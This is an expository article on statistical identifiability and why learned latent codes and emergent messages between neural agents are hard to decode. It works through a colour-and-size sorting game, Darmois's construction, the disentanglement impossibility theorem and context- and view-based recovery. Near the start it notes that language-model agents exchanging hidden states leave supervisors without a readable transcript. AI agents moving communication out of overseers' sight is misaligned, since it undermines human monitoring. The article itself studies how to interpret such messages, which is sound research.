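# Identifiability of Latent Representations and the Decoding of Learned Communication

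## What does it mean to identify a latent variable, and what is a learned message?

A statistical model is identifiable when the probability distribution of the observable data determines the model's unknown parts, either uniquely or to within a family of possibilities that differ in a known way. The unknown parts often include latent variables, which are unobserved quantities assumed to generate the observed data. For example, the position of a lamp affects every pixel of a photograph, but the image file does not record it.

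Neural networks that learn to communicate raise the same problem. Networks that train together on a shared task can develop signals whose meanings nobody has specified. Researchers call this emergent communication, and *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) notes that they have so far done little to interpret the messages. Interpreting a message means inferring what produced it. This is an inference from observations to latent variables, so the limits described by identifiability theory apply.

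### A sender, a receiver and an outsider

Suppose two networks, a sender and a receiver, are trained on objects that each have a colour and a size. The sender sees one object and produces a message. The receiver sees only the message and has to put the object into one of four bins: red and small, red and large, blue and small, or blue and large. All four kinds of object are equally common. Training rewards the pair when the receiver chooses the right bin, regardless of what the message looks like.

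In the simplest version, the message is one of four symbols, say k, l, m and n. The protocol consists of the sender's rule for choosing a symbol and the receiver's rule for using it. Any of the 4! = 24 one-to-one assignments of symbols to bins earns a perfect score. Swapping k and n in both rules is a relabelling, and it does not change the score.

A message can also be a vector. Networks compute by passing lists of numbers from layer to layer. The list at a given layer and position is called an activation, or hidden state, and a sender can transmit it directly. *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this kind of communication between language models. The sender has an internal state $h(q)$ for a query $q$, a link $g$ turns that state into a message $x = g(h(q))$, and the receiver draws its response from a distribution that depends on both $q$ and $x$. Training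 changes only the link, and both language models stay frozen.

In the sorting game, let $c$ be a number for the object's hue and $s$ its width in centimetres. The message might then be the pair $(c+s,\; c-s)$. Each entry mixes hue and width, but the receiver can recover both, because half the sum of the entries is $c$ and half their difference is $s$.

A decoder is any procedure an outsider uses to turn a message or an activation into a statement of its content, such as "the object is red and large". The outsider may have only the messages, or may also have the receiver's actions. If the outsider has a set of objects paired with their messages, decoding is closer to filling in a dictionary. *Decoding Communications with Partial Information* (2025) studied an outsider who watches a community of agents but cannot see everything they observe. To infer anything, the outsider had to assume that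 the agents act rationally, and even then many optimal policies could fit the same observations.

The problem has become practical because language-model agents can now exchange hidden states instead of their usual text, which leaves anyone supervising them without a transcript to read. *StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents should exchange hidden states because turning them into words discards information. The review *Beyond tokens* (2026) covers a range of systems that pass internal vectors between agents.

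### Two models, one set of data

The economist Tjalling Koopmans named identifiability in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (1949) and explained it with the example of a faked demand equation. We can observe price and quantity in a market, but not the demand and supply lines, which both shift from period to period by unseen amounts that Koopmans already called latent variables. Each observation is a point where the two lines cross. Suppose a prankster adds two thirds of the demand equation to one third of the supply equation and presents the sum as the demand equation. Every data point satisfies the fake equation because it satisfies both originals. If the fake equation's slope also has a plausible sign, no amount of market data can distinguish it from the real demand equation.

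The modern version replaces the two lines with a general function. Write $z$ for the latent variables, $x$ for the observation and $f$ for the mixing function, the unknown function that turns one into the other:

$$x = f(z), \qquad z \sim p(z).$$

*Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2025) adds a noise term, which changes little here. In the sorting game, $z$ is the pair $(c, s)$, $x$ is the message, and $f$ is the sender's rule. Colour and size are latent because the decoder doesn't observe them, although the sender does.

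Now choose any invertible function $t$ on the latent space, and define $z' = t(z)$ and $f' = f \circ t^{-1}$. Then

$$f'(z') = f\big(t^{-1}(t(z))\big) = f(z) = x.$$

The algebra gives two rival accounts of the message $(c+s,\; c-s)$. In one, the latent variables are colour $c$ and size $s$, and the sender adds and subtracts them. In the other, the latent variables are $a = c+s$ and $b = c-s$, and the sender copies them. Both accounts give the same distribution over messages, so they are observationally equivalent.

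Whether the rival counts as a legitimate alternative depends on the analyst's assumptions. Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, prove that the remaining ambiguities are exactly the transformations that turn both one permitted mixing function into another and one permitted distribution of latent variables into another. Permitting fewer mixing functions or latent distributions can therefore reduce the ambiguity.

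The general definition follows. Let $\theta$ stand for everything unknown in the model, here $f$ and $p(z)$ together. As Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, put it, a model is identifiable up to an equivalence relation $\sim$ if

$$p_\theta = p_{\theta'} \;\Rightarrow\; \theta \sim \theta'.$$

In words, any two models that produce the same data distribution differ only in ways that $\sim$ allows. If $\sim$ is very permissive, the statement is true but useless. *ICE-BeeM* (2020) points out that the class of equivalent models has to be narrow enough to support meaningful conclusions.

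"Identifiability" also has two meanings. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes statistical identifiability, where separate training runs reach the same representation up to a simple transformation, from structural identifiability, where the representation matches the hidden factors that generated the data. If those factors are colour $c$ and size $s$, ten training runs could all settle on $c+s$ and $c-s$, agreeing perfectly with one another without separating colour from size.

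### What a guarantee leaves open

Five kinds of ambiguity recur in the literature. The table lists them roughly from the weakest guarantee to the strongest and applies each to the sorting game.

| Ambiguity that remains | What a decoder might recover | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Any invertible map | $(u,\; s+u^2)$ with $u = c+s^3$ | Almost everything except whether two objects differ |
| An invertible matrix | $(c+s,\; c-s)$ | Which directions in the space are colour and size |
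| Blocks | Three colour numbers, bent and mixed together, with size kept apart | What each number inside the colour block stands for |
| Reordering and separate rescaling | $(-3s,\; 2c)$ | Which output is which, its unit and its sign |
| None (exact recovery) | $(c,\; s)$ | No numerical fact, though the names are still missing |

Deep models with no further restriction belong in the top row. *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (2025) describes their ambiguity as the whole class of smooth invertible maps with smooth inverses, and the classical impossibility proofs establish this ambiguity formally. The matrix row is linear identifiability, which *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) defines as the condition that an invertible matrix relates the representations of any two equivalent models.

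*Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) introduced block identifiability. It divides the latent variables of an image into content, which operations such as cropping and recolouring leave unchanged, and style, which they change. A learner can recover the content variables as a group while they stay mixed with one another. In the sorting game, this matters when colour consists of three numbers, such as the amounts of red, green and blue. The decoder then recovers colour with no information about size mixed in, but it cannot separate out the amount of green.

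The levels in the middle of the table are not strictly ranked, because identification up to a matrix and block identification do not imply each other. A matrix can mix colour with size but cannot distort either nonlinearly. A block guarantee allows any amount of nonlinear distortion within the colour group but no mixing with size. Definitions vary enough between papers that Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, set out to formalise the levels and how they relate.

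A common result falls between the block row and the rescaling row. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2019) recovers each variable up to its own invertible function, so a decoder might get $s^3$ in place of $s$. The recovered variables are still disentangled, meaning that each depends on only one true latent variable. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the differences with an electrical circuit's temperature $T$, resistance $R$, current $I$ and voltage $V$. Recovery up to reordering and rescaling might give $(2T, -R, 0.5I, 3V)$, while recovery up to a matrix can give four numbers that each mix all four quantities.

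Ambiguity in the order and sign of latent variables is hard to remove, and usually doesn't need to be removed. As Nelson and colleagues remark, a picture doesn't determine whether a horizontal coordinate should run left to right or right to left. How much ambiguity is tolerable depends on the task. In Xi and Bloem-Reddy's precise version of this idea, a task is safe if its answer is the same for every equivalent model. Any invertible map is enough to check whether two messages describe identical objects, but to say which of two objects is larger, the decoder needs size separated from the other variables and with the correct sign.

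With four discrete symbols there is nothing to bend or rescale. The ambiguity is a permutation, one of the 24 assignments.

### Unlimited data and actual data

All of these definitions assume that the analyst knows the distribution of the observations exactly, which is impossible with a finite sample. Koopmans assumed this deliberately, to separate errors caused by small samples from limits that remain even when the sample is infinite. *A general theory of identification* (2020) similarly distinguishes identification, which concerns what there is to learn, from statistical inference, which concerns how to learn it from data.

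Collecting more of the same data therefore does not help with an identification problem. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (Manski, 2022) gives two remedies that can work, stronger assumptions and a different kind of data. Koopmans's market illustrates both together. Suppose rainfall affects the supply of a crop but not the demand for it. The prankster's false demand equation now contains a rainfall term that does not belong there, which shows that the equation is false. The supply equation remains as uncertain as before. In the sorting game, all 24 assignments remain possible after a million more messages, but one labelled message from each of three bins is enough to determine the entire code. This kind of outside information is called an anchor.

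Conversely, the data can determine a quantity in principle even though no realistic sample gives an accurate estimate of it. Suppose the message is $(c+s,\; c+1.001s)$ and the decoder knows this rule. The average size of the objects equals 1,000 times the difference between the averages of the two entries, so the decoder can calculate it exactly from exact averages. But an error of 0.01 in one of those averages changes the estimate by 10 centimetres. *What can be estimated?* (2019) shows that this sensitivity has no limit for some identifiable quantities, and that nobody can estimate them even in principle.

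Identification arguments can show that a parameter is recoverable in principle, but they also leave open which data will make the estimate precise. In a simulation of choices under uncertainty, *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) found that doubling the number of uncertain choices cut the error in one parameter by 27.1%, while swapping in an equal number of risky choices brought no clear gain. Neither result followed from the theory of which parameters were identifiable.

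### Carrying, fixing and naming

Someone who says they have decoded a message may be making any of three claims, each of which can be true when another is false. The claims are that the message carries the information, that the data uniquely determine the latent variables, and that the decoder describes those variables correctly in words.

A message carries colour if knowing the message reduces uncertainty about colour. Suppose the bins differed only by size. The sender could then use one symbol for small and another for large, and no decoder could recover the colour. Researchers can test what messages carry by measuring the statistical dependence between messages and what the sender observed. They can also test whether the receiver uses that content by swapping messages between examples, as *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) does with the internal memory that one language model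 relays to another. If the receiver sorts just as well with a message about some other object, it was not using the original message's specific content, though that content may still have been there.

A message can contain information that a receiver can't use without knowing the code. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), messages encoded the sender's own state, and communication raised task success by 0.288. Communication between senders and receivers from different training runs raised it by an average of 0.001.

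Preserving all the information does not identify the latent variables either. The pair $(c+s,\; c-s)$ contains colour and size in full, but the rival account with $a$ and $b$ fits it equally well. The problem is harder if every red object is large and every blue one small, because "red" and "large" are then true of exactly the same messages, and we cannot tell them apart from any record of this tray. The circuit of Joshi and colleagues has the same problem. Temperature determines resistance, and current and resistance determine voltage, so the four quantities vary in only two independent ways. Which of these quantities a representation "really" encodes depends on the level of description someone needs, which cannot be determined from the representation.

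Naming a latent variable requires information from outside the messages. Even a decoder that has perfectly disentangled one variable produces only unlabeled numbers. Moran and Aragam point out that "size" alone may mean physical size, file size or the size of a population, and that researchers use concept labels or other annotations to specify which is meant. A decoder can isolate size but label it as weight, or get the sign wrong and report every large object as small.

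The available vocabulary may also fit the code poorly. *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (2026) compared a code that agents had developed to steer a vehicle to a goal with a list of candidate meanings over 25 training runs. The code carried information about the goal's sector (a lift of 0.176 on the paper's measure) and the required steering direction (0.167) almost equally, with traces of distance and elapsed time. A decoder that translated each symbol as a sector name would often get the sector right but miss the steering instruction in the same symbol.

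## Why do observations alone not fix the latent variables?

The message $(c+s,\; c-s)$ could also be explained by latent variables that are the sum and the difference of colour and size. Assuming that the latent variables vary independently of one another is reasonable, but too weak to exclude this explanation. The simplest proof uses only a rotation.

### A rotation that leaves no trace

Measure colour $c$ and size $s$ in standard deviations from the average object. Suppose that they are independent and that each follows the standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

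$$p(c,s) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\exp\!\left(-\frac{c^2+s^2}{2}\right).$$

Only the squared distance from the average object, $c^2+s^2$, enters the formula, so the cloud of objects looks the same from every direction. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

$$a = \frac{c+s}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad b = \frac{s-c}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Since $a^2+b^2 = c^2+s^2$, the new variables are again independent standard Gaussians. The object at $(1, 1)$ moves to $(1.414, 0)$.

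If a decoder infers $a$ and $b$ and labels $a$ "colour", that label actually refers to an equal mix of colour and size. The decoder assigns the same colour, 1, to an object with $c = 1.414$ and average size and to an object with average colour and $s = 1.414$. Knowing the distribution of the true latent variables in advance would not help an outsider rule out $a$ and $b$, because they have exactly the same distribution.

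Any other angle works as well as 45 degrees. Statisticians have long known this problem as factor rotation in factor analysis, which explains a set of measurements by a few Gaussian factors. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) explains it by counting. Variances and covariances completely determine a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. Ten measurements have 55 of them, too few to determine the 100 unknown entries of a ten-by-ten mixing matrix.

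The Gaussian is a special case when the mixing function is a matrix. If colours and sizes are spread evenly over a range, the objects fill a square, and rotation can turn the square into a diamond. The diamond's coordinates are not independent, because at the tip where $a$ is largest, $b$ has only one possible value. If the mixing function is a matrix and at most one latent variable is Gaussian, independence determines the latent variables up to order and scale. This result underlies independent component analysis (ICA), which recovers latent variables by searching for independent ones. The result no longer holds when the mixing function can be nonlinear.

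### Manufacturing independence

The French statistician Georges Darmois showed in 1952 how to turn any two observed variables into independent ones. The recipe, as Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, set it out, applies cumulative distribution functions one after another:

$$y_1 = P(X_1 \le x_1), \qquad y_2 = P(X_2 \le x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1).$$

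The first new variable, $y_1$, is the fraction of messages whose first entry is no larger than this message's. This rank is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The second, $y_2$, is the message's rank by its second entry among messages with the same first entry. Within every such group, $y_2$ is also spread evenly between 0 and 1, so it is independent of $y_1$. Any further entries are ranked the same way, each among the messages that agree on all earlier entries.

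Suppose colour and size are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the message is $(c+s,\; c-s)$ as before. Take the messages whose first entry $c+s$ is at most 1. Among those with the same first entry, $c$ is spread evenly between 0 and $c+s$, so the recipe gives

$$y_1 = \frac{(c+s)^2}{2}, \qquad y_2 = \frac{c}{c+s}.$$

Similar formulas cover the other half of the messages. Like colour and size, these variables are independent and evenly spread, but each one depends on both colour and size. An object with $c = 0.2$ and $s = 0.6$ has $y_2 = 0.25$, and so does an object with $c = 0.1$ and $s = 0.3$. A decoder that treated $y_2$ as colour would report the same colour for both.

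The recipe also gives a different answer if it starts with the second entry of the message. The object with $c = 0.2$ and $s = 0.6$ then comes out as $(0.18, 0.33)$ instead of $(0.32, 0.25)$. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1999) generalised the argument, showing that infinitely many solutions always exist if nothing limits the mixing function. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja, 2001) restates this result. One way to generate these solutions is to multiply the observations by different invertible matrices before applying the recipe, which generally gives different independent variables.

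If we required only that the latent variables be independent, we could even call any single entry of the message a latent variable, which Hyvärinen and colleagues called absurd in their paper on auxiliary variables. Knowing that the latent variables are not Gaussian does not help either, because we can transform each $y_i$ further to give it any distribution we like.

Gresele and colleagues also point out that the recipe produces independent variables even when the true latent variables are not independent. For example, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are independent even if red objects tend to be large. So an outsider who extracts independent variables from a set of messages has no evidence that these are the true latent variables, or even that the true latent variables are independent.

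### The theorem about disentanglement

In the 2010s many researchers hoped that neural networks would learn the separate factors behind images from unlabeled data. Their main tool was the variational autoencoder (VAE), in which one network compresses each image into a short list of numbers with random noise added, and a second network rebuilds the image from the list. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and pushes the numbers towards independent standard Gaussians, a distribution that rotation leaves unchanged.

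Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this hope had no general foundation. Let $z$ consist of two or more independent latent variables with a joint density. Then there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ such that $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, while almost everywhere

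$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j.$$

The second condition means that a small change in any one of the true variables changes every one of the rival variables. A representation that is perfectly disentangled with respect to $z$ is therefore entangled with respect to $f(z)$. Both sets of latent variables give the same distribution of images, so a method that uses only images cannot distinguish between them.

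The proof replaces each latent variable with its rank, converts the rank into a standard Gaussian value, rotates the Gaussian vector, and reverses the first two steps. For the object with $c = 0.2$ and $s = 0.6$, the Gaussian values are $-0.84$ and $0.25$. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives $-0.42$ and $0.77$, which convert back to $(0.34, 0.78)$. The message $(0.8, -0.4)$ now has four readings, and in every row of the table the two variables are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1.

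| Account of the message $(0.8, -0.4)$ | First latent variable | Second latent variable |
|---|---|---|
| True colour and size | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Darmois's recipe, first entry first | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Darmois's recipe, second entry first | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Gaussian rotation, converted back | 0.34 | 0.78 |

Locatello and colleagues then tested how the methods of the time performed in practice. They trained six variants of the VAE on seven sets of synthetic images, using six strengths of the extra training penalty and 50 random seeds for each combination, for a total of 12,600 models. The factors behind each image, such as an object's shape and position, were known, so they could score every trained model for disentanglement on six measures.

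The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores on average, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The researchers attributed the rest to the random seed, whose effect was large enough that a run with a bad setting often scored higher than one with a good setting.

Some models scored well, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify them without labels. Quantities that need no labels, such as the error in rebuilding the images, showed no clear relation to disentanglement. The researchers also used labels from one data set to choose settings, then reused those settings. With a new seed but the same data set and measure, the chosen settings produced a model at least as good as a randomly selected one in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% on a different data set, and to 54.9% when the measure changed too, which is not much better than chance.

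These 2018 results come from small models trained on synthetic images, all with the same network architecture. They still suggest that the theorem matters in practice, because the random seed would have affected the results much less if something in the methods had reliably led training to the true factors.

### What is ruled out

The theorems show that no procedure is guaranteed to recover the true latent variables if it receives only the distribution of the observations and assumes only that the latent variables are independent and the mixing function is invertible. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that this holds even with infinite data. Gresele and colleagues note that replacing independence with any other fixed distribution for the latent variables is not enough either when the observations are separate draws from one unchanging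 distribution.

A procedure may still find the right variables by luck, or because the data happen to suit it. The theorems also don't rule out recovery with further structure. Darmois's recipe doesn't use the order of the observations, so a method that uses changes over time can avoid the ambiguity it creates, as can one that restricts the mixing function. Labels help too. Zhou and Klindt (2026) prove in *Complete or Sparse* that the best encoders trained on labelled data are linear in the latent variables if the representation has enough dimensions.

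The theorem of Locatello and colleagues covers continuous variables, but the four-symbol code has a similar problem. All four bins are equally common, so each symbol makes up a quarter of the messages under any of the 24 assignments. If the bins had held 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the objects, an outsider who knew those figures from a source other than the messages could have worked out a perfect code by counting symbols.

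### When does a helpful bias count as an assumption?

A common reply is that real networks have inductive biases, which are features of the architecture or training that favour some of the solutions that fit the data over others. This reply has considerable support in the case of VAEs. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) traces the bias to a design choice made for convenience, in which the noise in each latent number is independent of the noise in the others. This pushes the second network towards a solution in which small changes in different latent numbers alter the image in perpendicular directions. The effect resembles principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most.

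A VAE therefore tends to separate factors by how much they change the image. According to *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019), moving a shape usually affects more pixels than resizing it, so position and size can end up in separate latent numbers. However, this separation depends on the pixels, which can be altered without changing the factors.

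Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, made small changes to every image in two standard data sets so that the directions of greatest local variation no longer lined up with the factors. They left the factors themselves unchanged. The leading VAE methods then failed to disentangle the factors, while a method that relies on how the factors change over time performed as well as before. The VAEs' earlier success had depended on the alignment between local variation and the factors in the original data sets.

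A bias counts as an identifying assumption only if it defines a set of permitted models that includes the true model and is identifiable up to a harmless ambiguity, such as the order of the variables. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) makes a similar point in calling for biases on the data sets as well as on the models. A bias in training alone might produce agreement between runs, which Nelson and colleagues call statistical identifiability, but the shared answer could still be false.

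Some papers now explicitly distinguish assumptions about the data from biases that apply only during estimation. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) describes one of its conditions, a preference for sparse dependencies, as a bias of this kind. But it justifies the preference by claiming that the hidden world is simple, which is an assumption about the data and could be false.

*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) turns the VAE's bias into an assumption about the world. It defines factors as variables that affect the observations in perpendicular directions, and it requires that every combination of factor values can occur. Under some technical conditions, it proves that the factors are then identifiable up to reordering and a separate transformation of each. This result is better read as an example of the kind of added assumption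 that the impossibility results make necessary, since Locatello and colleagues excluded recovery only for arbitrary models. The paper instead presents it as a challenge to those results.

The sorting game shows what can go wrong when the assumption is false. In the message $(c+s,\; c-s)$, a small change in colour moves the message along $(1, 1)$ and a small change in size moves it along $(1, -1)$. These directions are perpendicular, as the assumption requires. But the rival account, in which the sender copies $a = c+s$ and $b = c-s$, also meets this requirement. If colours and sizes fill a square, the second condition selects colour and size, because $a$ and $b$ fill only a diamond. But if the tray has no objects that are extreme in both colour and size, so that colour and size fill the diamond, then the messages fill a square and the same condition selects the sum and the difference. The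 outsider could not detect this error from the messages and would have to examine the tray.

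## Which added assumptions make recovery possible?

Suppose the sender describes objects from several trays, and each message comes with its tray number. Colour $c$ and size $s$ are independent Gaussian variables in every tray. Both have a variance of 1 in tray 1, but in tray 2 colour has a variance of 4 and size still has a variance of 1. The rotated variables $a = (c+s)/\sqrt{2}$ and $b = (s-c)/\sqrt{2}$ are also independent in tray 1, but in tray 2 they have a correlation of −0.6. An outsider who assumes that the latent variables are independent within every tray can therefore reject $a$ and $b$ without seeing the objects.

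Researchers have proved that latent variables can be recovered using contexts like the tray number, a second view of the same object, messages whose parts each depend on few latent variables, or interventions on the latent variables themselves. These approaches differ in what the outsider has to know and in how much ambiguity they leave.

### Contexts

Hyvärinen and colleagues call the extra information an auxiliary variable, $u$. It could be a time, a class label, the previous observation or the sound that accompanies an image. They allow any smooth and invertible mixing function, and they assume that the latent variables are independent once $u$ is known:

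$$\log p(z \mid u) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i(z_i, u).$$

Here $q_i$ is the log density of the $i$-th latent variable in context $u$. Colour and size may still be correlated when the trays are pooled, for example if one tray has mostly large red objects and another mostly small blue ones.

The context has to come from outside the message. Suppose the outsider has no tray numbers and uses the first entry of the message, $c+s$, instead. Among messages with $c+s = 0.8$, colour is exactly $0.8 - s$, so colour and size are completely dependent and the assumption fails. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that recovery using a context computed from the observations would contradict Darmois's result.

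Their training procedure turns the problem into classification. The outsider collects real pairs of a message and its tray number, then makes false pairs by shuffling the tray numbers. A neural network learns to distinguish real pairs from false ones using a score of the form

$$r(x, u) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \psi_i\big(h_i(x), u\big).$$

The network computes $n$ features $h_i(x)$ from the message alone, then compares each feature separately with the tray number and adds up the results. After training, the outsider discards the classifier and keeps the features. With unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible network and an invertible $h$, these features are the true latent variables, up to their order and a separate invertible function of each.

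### Why the contexts must vary enough

The proof shows how many contexts this takes. Let $y = h(x)$ be the learned features, and let $v$ be the unknown function that turns them into the true latent variables, so $z = v(y)$. We want to show that each $z_i$ depends on only one feature.

The best possible score is $\log p(x \mid u) - \log p(x)$. Rewriting both densities in terms of $z$ adds the same volume factor to each, and the two factors cancel. This leaves

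$$\sum_i \psi_i(y_i, u) = \sum_i q_i\big(v_i(y), u\big) - \log p\big(v(y)\big).$$

Differentiate both sides with respect to two different features, $y_j$ and $y_k$. Each term on the left contains only one feature, so the left side becomes zero. Writing $q_i'$ and $q_i''$ for the derivatives of $q_i$ with respect to $z_i$, we get

$$\sum_i \left[ q_i''\, \frac{\partial v_i}{\partial y_j}\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial y_k} + q_i'\, \frac{\partial^2 v_i}{\partial y_j\, \partial y_k} \right] = C_{jk}(y).$$

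The right side comes from $\log p(v(y))$ and is the same in every context. With two latent variables, the left side has four unknowns at any given point, because each variable contributes a product of slopes and a cross-derivative. Their coefficients, $q_i''$ and $q_i'$, change from context to context.

If we write the equation for five trays and subtract the first from the other four, the right sides cancel to zero, leaving four equations in four unknowns. Under the variability condition, the four rows of coefficients are linearly independent, so all four unknowns must be zero. In particular, the products of slopes are zero, so no latent variable responds to two features at the same point. Because $v$ is smooth and invertible, a latent variable also cannot switch features between points, so each one depends on a single feature everywhere.

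The proof has $2n$ unknowns for $n$ latent variables, so it needs $2n+1$ contexts, or 21 for ten latent variables. Hyvärinen and colleagues consider variability the only assumption in the theorem that is not weak or natural.

Having many trays isn't enough if they differ in too simple a way. Suppose colour and size are Gaussian with a variance of 1 in every tray, and only their averages change. Then $q_i'' = -1$ everywhere, so the products of slopes cancel when we subtract. The remaining equations require only that the cross-derivatives be zero, which $z_1 = y_1 + y_2$ satisfies. The rotation also remains possible, since $a$ and $b$ are independent in each of these trays, with rotated averages.

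### An identifiable autoencoder

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues added contexts to the VAE in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019). Their identifiable VAE (iVAE) learns a separate distribution of the latent numbers for each context, whereas a standard VAE pushes them towards one fixed distribution. The iVAE assumes that the latent numbers are independent within each context. It allows observations to be noisy and messages to have more entries than there are latent variables.

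The theorem covers latent variables from an exponential family, where the part of the log density that changes with context is a sum of $k$ fixed functions of the variable, with weights that depend on the context. For a Gaussian whose average and variance both change, the functions are $z$ and $z^2$, so $k = 2$. The iVAE needs $nk+1$ contexts whose weights differ in linearly independent ways. Recovering colour and size would take five trays if both averages and variances change, and three if only the variances do.

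These conditions determine the fixed functions of the latent variables up to an invertible matrix. If $k$ is at least 2, the matrix reduces to a reordering under mild smoothness conditions, though each variable may still undergo its own transformation. The same holds for $k=1$ if the fixed function both rises and falls, as $z^2$ does. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that the matrix cannot be reduced in this way for Gaussian variables when only their means change.

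In their simulations with five latent variables and 40 contexts of 1,000 samples each, the average correlation between recovered and true variables was above 0.95. An ordinary VAE and two variants designed for disentanglement failed on the same data. In another simulation, the average of one observed variable changed so much between contexts that it was enough to identify the context. An earlier method trained by classification then identified contexts accurately without separating the latent variables, so an outsider shouldn't treat high classification accuracy as evidence of recovery.

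The published paper also claimed identifiability for discrete observations. Khemakhem and colleagues later found an error in the proof and withdrew the claim, though their simulations still suggest that recovery is possible. The discrete case matters for communication because many learned messages are strings of symbols.

Contexts can still help in the four-symbol version of the sorting game. Suppose colour and size are independent in a new tray where 60% of the objects are red and 70% are small. The four symbols then have frequencies of 42% (red and small), 18% (red and large), 28% (blue and small) and 12% (blue and large). Because colour and size are independent, multiplying the frequencies of two symbols that differ in both properties gives the same product as multiplying the frequencies of the other two. Only one way of pairing the symbols meets this condition, since $0.42 \times 0.12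 = 0.18 \times 0.28$. The outsider now knows which symbols are opposites, which cuts the 24 possible assignments to eight, but still doesn't know which property is colour or which value of each property is which.

In a communication setting, the context might be a session, a task or a stage of a game. The mixing function must stay the same while the distribution of the latent variables changes, so the sender must use one code for every tray. This could be a poor assumption for language-model agents, because a new task changes the prompt, and the prompt may affect both how the model represents a property and how often that property occurs.

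### A second view

Two messages about the same object can take the place of a message and a context. Gresele, Rubenstein and colleagues (2019), in *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem*, compare this to deciphering the Rosetta Stone with only two texts, both in unknown languages. One sender might describe an object as $x_1 = f_1(z)$, while a second sender, who sees the object less clearly, describes it as

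$$x_2 = f_2\big(g(z, \epsilon)\big).$$

The function $g$ adds separate, independent noise to each latent variable. The two senders may use completely different codes.

The noise is necessary because if the second sender saw the object perfectly, $x_2$ would be an invertible function of $x_1$ and add no information. Any rival account of the first code would then extend to the second. With noise, a rival account must also explain the second sender's errors as separate errors in each of the account's own variables. For example, if the second sender sometimes misjudges colour alone, a rival account based on the sum and difference of colour and size must explain why errors occur in both of its variables at once.

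The learner is again trained by classification, this time to distinguish matched pairs of messages from pairs about different objects. Gresele and colleagues require that the distribution of the noisy version change in sufficiently varied ways with the true value. This condition closely resembles variability and uses $2n$ distinct values. The learner then recovers every latent variable from the clean view, up to their order and a separate invertible function of each.

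Gaussian noise can also be too simple here. If colour and size are standard Gaussians and the second sender's errors are Gaussian with equal variance, the rotated errors are independent too, so the rotation still can't be ruled out. Lyu and Fu (2022) later simulated this setting in *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, multiplying a Gaussian variable by a Laplacian one to produce noise that met the condition.

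If both senders see the object imperfectly, the learner can undo both codes but recovers only each sender's noisy version of the latent variables. Gresele and colleagues prove that this error disappears as the noise shrinks, and they give conditions under which a learner can recover the true values from an unlimited number of noisy views. They also show how to align the codes by comparing each feature of one message only with the feature in the same position in the other. An outsider would then know which features of the two codes correspond, but not what they mean.

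### Shared content

Both approaches so far require independent latent variables, at least within a context. Von Kügelgen and colleagues drop that requirement and recover less. They use pairs of observations in which the content variables stay exactly the same while the style variables may change. For example, a sender might describe two photographs of one object taken from different distances, where the object's colour stays the same but its apparent size changes.

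Their most practical theorem trains an encoder $g$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|g(x) - g(\tilde{x})\big\|^2 - H\big(g(x)\big),$$

where $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ are the two observations and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how widely the outputs spread. The first term penalises any difference between the outputs for a pair. An encoder that used apparent size would give different outputs whenever the distance changed, so the best encoder ignores it. The entropy term prevents the encoder from giving every object the same output, and it also makes the encoder keep all of the content.

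The content is block-identifiable, provided the mixing function is smooth and invertible, the number of content variables is known, and each style variable has a positive chance of changing within a pair. A style variable that never changes ends up in the content block.

In simulations with five content and five style variables, the recovered block explained at least 98% of the variance in the true content. It explained at most 7% of the variance in style when all the variables were independent, 37% when variables within each group were correlated, and 80% when content also influenced style. In the last case, content partly predicts style, so the high figure doesn't mean the block had failed. Accurately predicting size from a supposed colour block therefore doesn't prove that size leaked into it.

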